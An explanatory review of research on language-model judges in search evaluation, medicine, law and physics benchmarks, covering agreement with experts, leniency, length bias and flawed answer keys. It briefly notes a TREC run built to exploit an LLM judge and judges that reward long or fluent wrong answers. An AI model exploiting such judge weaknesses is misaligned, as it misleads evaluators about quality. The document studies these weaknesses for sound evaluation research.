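Machine relevance labels can also affect the scores of tests built from them, so labels that are good enough for ranking search engines may not be good enough for building another test. The same track scored written answers by how many essential facts they contained, and the organisers drew those facts from passages labelled relevant. When models did every step, the resulting ranking of answers agreed least with the ranking from the assessors' scoring. Agreement improved when people supplied the relevance labels and models did the rest.

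### The best systems are harder to rank

Clarke and Dietz, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, rejected the claim that machine labels could replace human ones. Their main evidence was that tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems. Among the top 15 it was 0.56, so machine and human labels ordered more than a fifth of system pairs differently. Most of the drop came near the top of the ranking, since tau was still about 0.84 when only the 15 weakest systems were removed.

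The run that ranked first with UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth with the assessors' labels, and the assessors' top run ranked sixth with UMBRELA's. Another run ranked fifth with machine labels and 28th with human ones, but its makers had built it to exploit this kind of judge. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its results, and agreement fell further.

The 27 queries are too few to be conclusive, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise. More queries would raise tau among the top systems if UMBRELA's errors are random, but not if they are biased towards certain kinds of system. The assessors' ranking is uncertain too, since a different 27 queries might have ranked the best systems differently.

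The study also had no second group of assessors grading the same passages, so it's impossible to tell whether 0.51 is worse than the agreement between two human rankings of the same 20 systems. For whole leaderboards, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from Ellen Voorhees of NIST. She observed that rankings based on different assessors' labels usually have a correlation above 0.9, and proposed treating rankings that similar as equivalent. The 2024 result falls just short of this threshold and the 2025 result just passes it, but the rule gives no expected correlation among the leaders.

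The 2025 scores show the same weakness, but further up the ranking. Among the top 20 runs by the assessors' labels, tau is still about 0.81. Among the top ten it falls to 0.51, with 11 of 45 pairs in the wrong order. The first- and second-ranked runs are the same under both sets of labels.

Most of the disagreements were over very small gaps. The runs that the assessors' labels ranked fourth to ninth were within 0.013 of each other on nDCG. If the gap between two of these runs varied across queries with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average gap over 22 queries would have a standard error of about 0.03, more than twice that 0.013 spread. Human labels on 22 queries would then be unable to order these runs reliably either.

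The evidence therefore doesn't show that machine labels are worse than a second assessor at choosing between leading systems, but nor does it show that they are good enough at this to replace assessors. A researcher who announces a new best search engine based on a small lead under machine labels would need human labels, and probably many more queries, to support that claim.

### Judges are usually too lenient

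In the 2024 comparison, the assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, and later work has mostly found the same tendency. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models grade passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks on UMBRELA's scale. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high, depending on the model and the year, and only 5% to 12% too low. They often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but seldom the top grade.

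Passage length also affected the grades. When the researchers had another model shorten passages without changing their meaning, the grades tended to fall. Longer versions of passages with low grades tended to get higher grades. A search engine that returns long passages could therefore gain an advantage over one that returns short ones.

When the models only had to say whether a passage was relevant, their average confidence was above 95% both when they were right and when they were wrong. Looking for grades the models were unsure of would therefore not have helped a developer find the bad ones.

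These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but larger ones can be lenient too. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, on legal search in Portuguese. Each model graded 812 pairs of queries and documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, using two prompts. Four of the court's auditors had graded the same pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. In their combined labels, 513 pairs were irrelevant, while GPT-5 mini marked only about 215 as irrelevant. All six combinations of model and prompt used "irrelevant" less often than any of the auditors.

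Machine labels are not always lenient, though. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models whether Wikipedia articles were relevant to queries from an older test collection. The table shows sensitivity and specificity for the 2009 queries, with specificity measured on irrelevant articles that search engines had ranked highly.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected |
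|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% |

The Llama model labelled far too many articles as relevant, while the two OpenAI models missed about four in ten relevant articles. An article counted as relevant even if only a short part of it was useful, and the OpenAI models may have missed some articles because they overlooked such parts.

The same model can be lenient on one collection and strict on another. Fernandes and Pereira tested Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text. On the court's documents, it graded 35% of pairs too high and 10% too low. On legislative proposals from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, it graded 15% too high and 20% too low. A correction worked out on one collection may therefore not suit another.

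### Some scores preserve the ranking better than others

In the legal test by Fernandes and colleagues, judges agreed modestly with auditors on individual items (weighted kappas of 0.32 to 0.53), and less than the auditors agreed with one another. The researchers then ranked 15 search systems using each judge's labels and compared the results with the ranking from the auditors' combined labels. How closely the rankings matched depended partly on the score the researchers used.

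| Score | What it rewards | Tau for the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | Relevant documents, especially near the top | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | A high position for the first relevant document | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Precision at 10 | The share of the first ten results that are relevant | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Recall at 10 | The share of all relevant documents found in the first ten results | 0.77 to 0.85 |

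Most judges reached the 0.9 threshold on the first two scores, and none did on precision or recall.

An invented example shows how leniency can damage precision more than nDCG. Two search engines each return ten documents. Engine A's first four are relevant and the rest are irrelevant. Engine B's first three are relevant, the next five are irrelevant, and the last two are loosely related. An expert grades the relevant documents 2 and everything else 0, so precision is 40% for A and 30% for B. A lenient judge grades B's two loosely related documents 1. If any grade above 0 counts as relevant, B's precision rises to 50%, above A's 40%.

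B's total, which is used to calculate nDCG, rises only from 4.26 to 4.85 because the two documents have low grades and low positions. A's total is still higher, at 5.12. Both engines answered the same query, so the highest possible total is the same for both and A stays ahead on nDCG. B would have wrongly won on nDCG as well if it had placed the two documents fourth and fifth and the judge had given each a 2.

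The differences in the table are fairly small. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 means about five pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.85 means about eight. Eight of the systems were variants of one keyword-search method. With only 46 queries, precision at 10 is unstable even with human labels, and the 90% intervals for nDCG often extended below 0.9. The results are a reason to prefer nDCG when labels come from a model, but they come from one legal collection, so they don't establish that precision and recall will always do worse.

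DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simpler prompt gave the most accurate grades, overrating documents by only 0.08 points on average on a scale from 0 to 2, but it had the lowest tau on nDCG of the six judges, at 0.81. Sabiazinho-4, when asked to explain its grades, overrated documents the most, by 0.52 points on average, but reached a tau of 0.92.

### TREC Auto-Judge

TREC tracks have chosen their judges separately, and the proposal for TREC Auto-Judge points out that there is little evidence that these choices are the best available. The project lets researchers test different judges on the same runs. Entrants score every system using anonymised runs and submit a leaderboard, and the organisers compute tau between it and the official leaderboard. The pilot used four tracks from TREC 2025, partly so that researchers could study the problem before commercial models had trained on the test data. *Auto-Judge*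 (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing judges across tasks.

One of the four tracks shows why a judge needs testing on more than one task. Its systems help readers decide whether to trust a news article by suggesting questions to ask about it and writing a report. The track's automatic judge, described in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), took about 13 hours on one graphics processor to assess all the submissions. For the reports, its ranking of 26 runs had a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking. For the questions, with 33 runs, tau was 0.68, so the judge put about 16% of pairs of runs in the wrong order, compared with 6% for the reports.

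TREC Auto-Judge's 2026 test uses runs from two new tracks, with entries due in October. This time, entrants had to submit their leaderboards before the human assessments were available, so they could not tune their judges to match those assessments.

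## How often do machine graders agree with specialists in medicine, law and other expert fields?

It takes a specialist to see that a drug dose is unsafe or that a legal precedent no longer holds. In most recent studies where specialists and a language model graded the same answers, the model agreed with the specialists about as often as the specialists agreed with one another, provided it had a detailed list of what a good answer should contain. With neither such a list nor a correct answer to compare with, agreement can be far lower, even for a current model.

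### Medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on open-ended health conversations, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the judge, OpenAI had two to five physicians decide whether a reply met a criterion, for each of 29,511 cases from 3,671 conversations. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights the verdicts "met" and "not met" equally, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one. Guessing scores about 0.5 at best. Physicians compared with their colleagues scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

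GPT-4.1 is now far behind the best models, but a newer judge did no better on the same cases. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, reports scores of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians. Disagreement among the physicians probably limits both judges' scores, since no judge can agree with two physicians who gave opposite verdicts.

Two judges can agree with physicians about equally well and still produce different scores. Gemma-4-31B gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points lower on the physicians' consensus criteria than OpenAI had reported. On the full benchmark, it gave gpt-oss-120b a higher score than OpenAI's best figure, even when gpt-oss-120b was set to reason less.

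*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, ran a smaller check on 52 of the English conversations. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, slightly below the physicians' 0.728. On the Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, a kappa of only 0.51.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, reports much higher agreement. Physicians broke the ideal answer to each case into small criteria and linked the medical claims to passages in clinical guidelines. In one case, the system has to assess the risk of liver scarring from the laboratory report of a patient with fatty liver disease. Three other physicians graded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 cases, making 1,296 verdicts each. The automatic grader matched their majority on 94.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.86). Each physician, compared with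 a consensus of the other two, averaged 92.3% (kappa 0.81).

These figures are not directly comparable with HealthBench's, which count agreement with each physician separately. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to match. The narrower criteria probably raised agreement too. Kappa fell to 0.70 on the step that needed the most judgement, applying published evidence to the particular patient, where the physicians also agreed least with one another. Since all the answers came from one model, the study can't show whether the grader would rank several models in the same order as physicians would.

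### Law

Lawyers often disagree about the quality of an answer, because a legal question can have more than one defensible solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic graders for legal answers, cites a 1968 experiment in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of only 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency.

Four benchmarks from 2026 compared their machine judges with specialists. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys and three machine judges decided whether answers to American legal research questions met each item on a list. *LexRubric* (2026) used a similar design for Chinese legal consultations and exams. *PLawBench* (2026) covers practical tasks in Chinese law. *BenGER* (2026) covers German case solutions, which its judge scores on ten general criteria using a reference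 solution. Some of the figures below come from Nagl's review.

| Benchmark | What the specialists graded | Agreement among specialists | Agreement between judge and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues | 341 criteria, in 45 answers | Kappa 0.64 between two attorneys | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority |
| *LexRubric* | 50 cases | Not reported | Kappa 0.59 |
| *PLawBench* | At least 10% of questions in each area | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 with the specialists' average | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 |
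| *BenGER* | 45 case solutions | Reliability of one grader 0.63 | Correlation 0.76 with the graders' average |

In the first row, the judges did about as well as another attorney would, and the data don't show that they did better. The judges matched the attorneys' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, while two attorneys agreed on 83.4%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because matching a majority is different from matching one other attorney. If the attorneys' mistakes were independent, each attorney would be right about 91% of the time, and a fourth attorney of the same skill would match the majority on about 89% of items. If all the disagreements fell on items where any attorney's verdict is equally likely to go either way, the fourth attorney would match the majority on only 83.4%. The judges' results fall between these two estimates.

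A fairer method is the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, which sets aside one expert at a time and compares both the judge and that expert with the remaining experts. Nagl reports that a judge for a benchmark of Swiss law exams passed this test. However, the three experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.49, which made it easier for the judge to match them.

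Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge although Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about as many items as it wrongly failed, so its pass rate of 66.3% was close to the attorneys' 67.7%. Gemini was stricter and passed 61.0%. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a judge that errs mostly in one direction could shift the final scores a lot.

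### Why a judge accepts a fluent wrong answer

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a judgement bias when a model judge favours long or confident answers whatever their content, and a judgement error when the judge lacks the knowledge to see that an answer is wrong. A judge that can't work out the right answer can rely on little except how plausible an answer looks, and language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

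In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ability to grade an answer depends on its ability to solve the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, for example on how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict, which probably makes the agreement figures higher than they would be in practice.

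Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. They ran each judge with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts.

| Task | GPT-4o's own attempt at the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
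|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading one answer | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grading one answer | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Choosing between two answers | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing between two answers | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o graded single answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, it did little better than chance unless it was given a human-written reference answer. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help, because that answer was wrong. Choosing between two answers looks easier, partly because every pair in the test contained one right answer and one wrong one, which is often not the case in real comparisons.

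The reference made more difference than the size of the judge. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts better when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did without them. The correctness of the reference matters most. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges averaged a kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. Their average was 0.46 with no references and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. An expert may therefore be able to check a model's reference answers instead of writing new ones, but the answers do need checking. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the questions from the existing test, 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

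### The same weakness in a 2026 judge

The judges in *No Free Labels* are all now out of date, and a stronger model can answer more of the questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found the same dependence on a reference in Claude Opus 5.5. Their 755 questions cover findings from research on perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of cell across many papers. The researchers could calculate the correct answers from a database of 45,441 records, so no specialists did the grading.

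Six systems, all built on the same small model, answered the questions. One had no access to documents, four searched published papers, and one could query the database. Three judges graded the 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

| Judge | Kappa with the answer key | Kappa with the passages or data the system had used | Kappa with only the question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
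| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Opus ranked all six systems correctly when it had the answer key. When it had only the question and the system's answer, it put 2 of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-14B put 7 pairs in the wrong order and ranked the system with no documents first, though that system had answered only 4.2% of questions correctly.

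Opus's mistakes were also unevenly spread across the systems. Without the key or the database output, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched papers. It therefore scored the database system at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. That system still ranked first because it led by a wide margin, but an error of this size could easily change the order of systems with closer scores.

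These questions are an extreme case because neither a person nor a model can check a median over hundreds of papers by reading the answer and a few passages. But on questions about a single paper, Opus still accepted 35% of wrong answers without the key and 30% with retrieved passages. A paper may report results for many test devices, and a figure for the wrong device looks as believable as the right one.

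A judge can also miss something it is able to detect because of how its instructions are worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations that models gave for turning down a request. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated an explanation with useful advice above one without it only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one judge, Luna, reached 97%. The researchers had an exact check that supplied the right verdicts, and without it they couldn't have known which judge to trust with the better question.

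### How much a rubric adds

A rubric leaves the judge less to work out than a reference answer does, because it lists what any good answer must contain and how much each part is worth, while a reference answer shows one good solution. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the particular task improves a judge's agreement with people on legal grading more than anything else.

In one study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 agreed more closely with human graders of German law exams when it received both the model solution and the grading scheme. Its weighted kappa with them rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law. The scheme helped more than the solution. However, the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders, and the study covered only 87 scripts. On 205 scripts from four American law exams, GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades was 0.78 to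 0.93 with the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that a cheap judge with a complete rubric can replace an expensive one. Its evidence is that judges agreed with one another on 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, which doesn't show that they agreed with examiners. The solar-cell results suggest that a judge's ability still matters, since Qwen3-14B had the same answer key as Opus but a much lower kappa.

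A model grading with a rubric can also miss an error that ruins an otherwise good answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board, which requires candidates to write a judgment. A model grader with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three of these judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave the same three 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors. The model's scores were probably higher because it added up points for everything the text got right, whereas an examiner fails a judgment that decides the case wrongly. The sample is only three texts and the grader dates from 2025, but a medical answer with nine correct statements and one fatal dose would raise the same problem.

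Adding more judges may not fix such errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when a specialised grading model erred on HealthBench items, three general-purpose judges repeated its wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. The median of the three never beat the best single judge. However, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites an earlier study in which pooling three models raised weighted kappa with expert marks by up to 0.15. The judges in that study had the full grading materials, so more of their remaining errors may have been random, and pooling cancels random errors.

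### Comparing two answers

Specialists sometimes find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for 30 commercial law tasks. For every task, practising attorneys both scored the work with rubrics and compared it in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order, per task, was 0.91 for their comparisons and 0.15 for their rubric scores. Nagl reports 0.38 from comparisons and 0.20 from rubrics for a GPT-5.4 judge, so comparing helped the judge too, but its comparisons matched the intended order much less closely than the attorneys' did.

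The experiment probably overstates how well comparison works. The researchers created the three levels by changing the instructions to the model, which tends to make a text better or worse in every respect. A general impression is then enough to tell the levels apart. Real answers more often differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric is designed to detect. Comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough for a hospital or law firm to use.

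An earlier study found a clear gap between the judgements of specialists and those of a language model when both compared answers without a rubric. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared two models' answers to 25 questions from its field.

| Field | Agreement among specialists | Agreement between GPT-4 and specialists |
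|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% |

Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 percentage points in each field. The specialists' comments explain some of the gap. One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, whereas GPT-4's explanations often overlooked harmful advice. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a patient. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages shouldn't be used to predict how a current judge would perform.

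### Gaps in the evidence

The evidence from 2026 judges is strongest in medicine and law, but even there the studies are small because specialists are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) notes that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. The figures for finance, dietetics and mental health all come from judges released in 2024 or earlier. The solar-cell study compares its judges with a calculated key, so it can't show how well they would agree with a chemist about an open-ended answer.

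In law, Nagl searched for studies up to October 2026 and found none that deliberately tested whether a machine grader gives fair credit to a defensible solution that differs from the expected one. German courts require examiners to accept such solutions. The machine grader in *BenGER* disagreed with people most over presentation and over results that candidates reached by a different route from the model solution.

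In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 Thai bar exam essay answers. They agreed well where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two reasonable readings. Most of the LLM judges agreed with the majority of examiners, and none reproduced the minority's reading.

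## What does agreement mean when the experts disagree or are wrong?

The Thai bar examiners disagreed because the grading rules allowed two readings, so neither side was wrong. In other cases, an expert's label is wrong. The two cases look the same in an agreement figure but need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to show each expert the other's reasoning. A physicist who sees a slip in their own algebra will correct the answer, while a lawyer who reads a rule differently may have no reason to change theirs.

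### Experts who differ without being wrong

The four auditors who graded legal search results for Fernandes and colleagues all knew the documents well because they had helped to curate them, but they agreed fully on only 54% of the 812 query-document pairs. Their grades were one level apart on another 28%. On the remaining 18%, at least one auditor called the document relevant and another called it irrelevant. Most of the full agreement was on irrelevant documents.

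One of the queries was "regimento interno", meaning rules of procedure. The court has such rules, its training institute has its own, and later acts have amended both. One auditor could reasonably accept all of these documents, another could accept only the rules themselves, and a third could reject anything about the institute. The auditors saw only the query, with no description of what the searcher wanted, so they could not tell which interpretation was right.

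Combining such labels can produce a grade that nobody gave. Fernandes and colleagues averaged the grades and rounded the result. If two auditors grade a document 0 and two grade it 2, the official label is 1, "partially relevant", and a judge that agrees with either pair counts as wrong.

In a much larger example from library cataloguing, *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared the subject headings that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had given to the same 465,187 works. A heading can be a broad term, such as "Sociology", or a broad term with subdivisions, such as "Sociology--Research". The libraries mostly agreed on what a work was about but differed on how finely to describe it. All three shared at least one broad term for 93.3% of the works, but their full sets of headings were identical for only 39.4%.

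Libraries often copy each other's records, which could have inflated these figures. Tang therefore repeated the comparison on 67,624 works that three separate agencies had catalogued, and agreement fell by only four or five points.

If a developer used one library's headings as the answer key and required an exact match, even another professional cataloguer would lose many points. Tang offers several keys instead. The loosest accepts any heading that at least one library used, including one cataloguer's mistakes. The strictest accepts only headings that all the libraries used, which leaves out some that a competent cataloguer might well choose. It therefore helps to report results for both.

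Voorhees observed that rankings of search engines usually change little when other qualified assessors supply the labels, so disagreement among experts doesn't always matter for ranking. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) cites later findings that less qualified assessors were not interchangeable with experts, and that an assessor's systematic errors could change a ranking even when agreement on individual labels stayed high.

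Telling one model to play several assessors doesn't replace a varied panel of people. Mohtadi and colleagues tried five roles, including a subject expert and a checker of evidence, with six models. The labels mostly stayed close to those the same model gave without a role. Assigning roles is still useful for finding out which search engines' scores depend on the instructions.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

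If experts disagree with each other, a judge can't agree with all of them, and it's unclear what agreement figure would be good enough. Calderon and colleagues answer this by comparing the judge with each expert in turn. Their Alternative Annotator Test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For labels that are categories, it works like this:

1. Set one person aside.
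2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the person's figure exceeds the model's by less than a fixed allowance. The allowance exists because machine labels are much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points when the people are experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers.
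5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three doctors and a model label 100 answers, and the model and the first doctor are each compared with the other two doctors. The model matches them better on 10 answers, the first doctor matches them better on 15, and the remaining 75 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model scores 85% and the doctor 90%. The gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 5 points, which puts it three standard errors below the allowance of 20, so the model succeeds against this doctor. With the allowance of 10 used for crowdworkers, the gap would be only about one standard error below the allowance, and the model would fail.

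A pass justifies using the model instead of hiring one more person from the same pool to label more items of the same kind. It doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert, since the model in the example did slightly worse than the doctor and still passed.

Agreement with annotators does not show that the labels are true. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for category labels, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible result. When the majority is wrong, a judge scores lower for giving the right answer. A model can also pass their test because the annotators it is compared with are poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

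A model can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on part of it. In one dataset used by Calderon and colleagues, six skilled annotators scored pictures of skin lesions for features linked to melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against all six. When the researchers looked at each feature separately, every model they tried passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The overall result would have misled a clinic that needed those two features scored.

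The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the swap, using a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two annotators. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by clearly less than 10%.

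The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, though more attempts mean more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task. On a dataset about loneliness, the human panels' agreement was 0.90, and even the best model's labels reduced it to 0.61.

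Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They recommend running the test within each group if a minority's view matters, as it may when people judge whether a reply is offensive.

Passing the test means little if the people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in several of their datasets on people's preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

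One dataset, of pictures of everyday objects, also had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy there, probably because different people made different mistakes. It would be a worse guide where experts had all learned the same wrong thing.

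### What wrong expert labels do to a score

If an expert is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no labels, a perfect judge will disagree with the expert on exactly those items and score 95%. A worse judge can score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the expert. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 930 | 20 |
| Expert wrong | 10 | 40 |

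The judge mislabels 60 of the 1,000 items, so its true accuracy is 94%. On 40 of those 60, the expert gives the same wrong label, which counts as agreement. The two agree on 970 items in all, so the judge's agreement score is 97%. A perfect judge would score 95%, because it would disagree with the expert on the 50 items the expert gets wrong.

In general, let e be the expert's error rate, j the judge's, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. With yes-or-no labels,

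agreement = 1 − e − j + 2b

A perfect judge has j = 0 and b = 0, and scores 1 − e. An imperfect judge scores higher when 2b is larger than j, that is, when more than half of its mistakes are also the expert's. If the judge's mistakes were independent of the expert's, b would be only 0.3% in this example and agreement would fall to 89.6%.

A model trained on the same textbooks the experts studied, or on the experts' own labels, is quite likely to share their mistakes. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the experts may therefore pick the one that best reproduces their errors.

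Expert errors also matter more as models improve. If an expert is wrong on 5% of items and a model judge makes independent mistakes on 20%, the expert is wrong in about 17% of their disagreements. That share rises to about 72% if the judge is wrong on only 2% of items.

### Errors in benchmarks that experts wrote

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how common such errors are by having specialists review questions from six physics benchmarks. For each answer marked wrong, the reviewers decided whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was faulty. For example, one benchmark's automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity as √6P/18.

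The clearest result comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory. The reviewers found 30 of them faulty, repaired 29, for example by adding a missing assumption, and dropped one. The average score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The grader did not change, so the rise came from the changes to the questions and answer key.

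Reviewers checked physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of hard questions written by specialists, and removed 86 of the original 202 physics questions as faulty. The model's score then rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47% to about 82% even if the questions were sound, so the new score is only as trustworthy as the reviewers' decisions about which questions were faulty.

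The selection may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because the reviewers looked only at questions that this model had failed. A faulty question would have stayed in the test if GPT-5.6-Sol was marked right on it, even if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was marked wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points before the audit to 3.0 afterwards.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors in new answers from leading researchers. They collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One problem, about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, requires adapting equations from a paper about five dimensions and solving them numerically. The answers were numbers or other results that a program could compare with the key, so the benchmark needed no judge.

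OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, all of Astra's disputed answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Under the original answer key, the best system in the test would have lost points for answers that were more accurate than the experts' own.

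### What should count as the standard?

For many tasks, there is nothing to check a human label against. Omar and colleagues argue that human judgement defines the correct label for tasks such as assessing the quality of a reply to an open request. Tang takes a similar view of cataloguing, drawing on the library theorist Hjørland, who holds that a book's subject depends partly on the purpose of the person describing it. On this view, a judge that overrules readers about what is useful to them is applying the wrong standard, however good the reasons it gives.

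When a question has a correct answer, though, a vote among experts doesn't determine it. The physicists changed their solutions because a calculation showed they had made a mistake. In such fields an expert's label is strong evidence about the correct answer, but a proof, a calculation or a careful review of the arguments should override it.

The two positions mostly apply to different questions, so an evaluator can hold both. But expert work often involves both kinds of question. A doctor who grades a chatbot's reply considers whether the dose is safe and whether the patient will be overwhelmed by detail. A single grade for the whole reply doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement. An evaluator who uses separate criteria can check the dose against clinical guidelines and leave the amount of detail to a panel, preferably one that includes patients.

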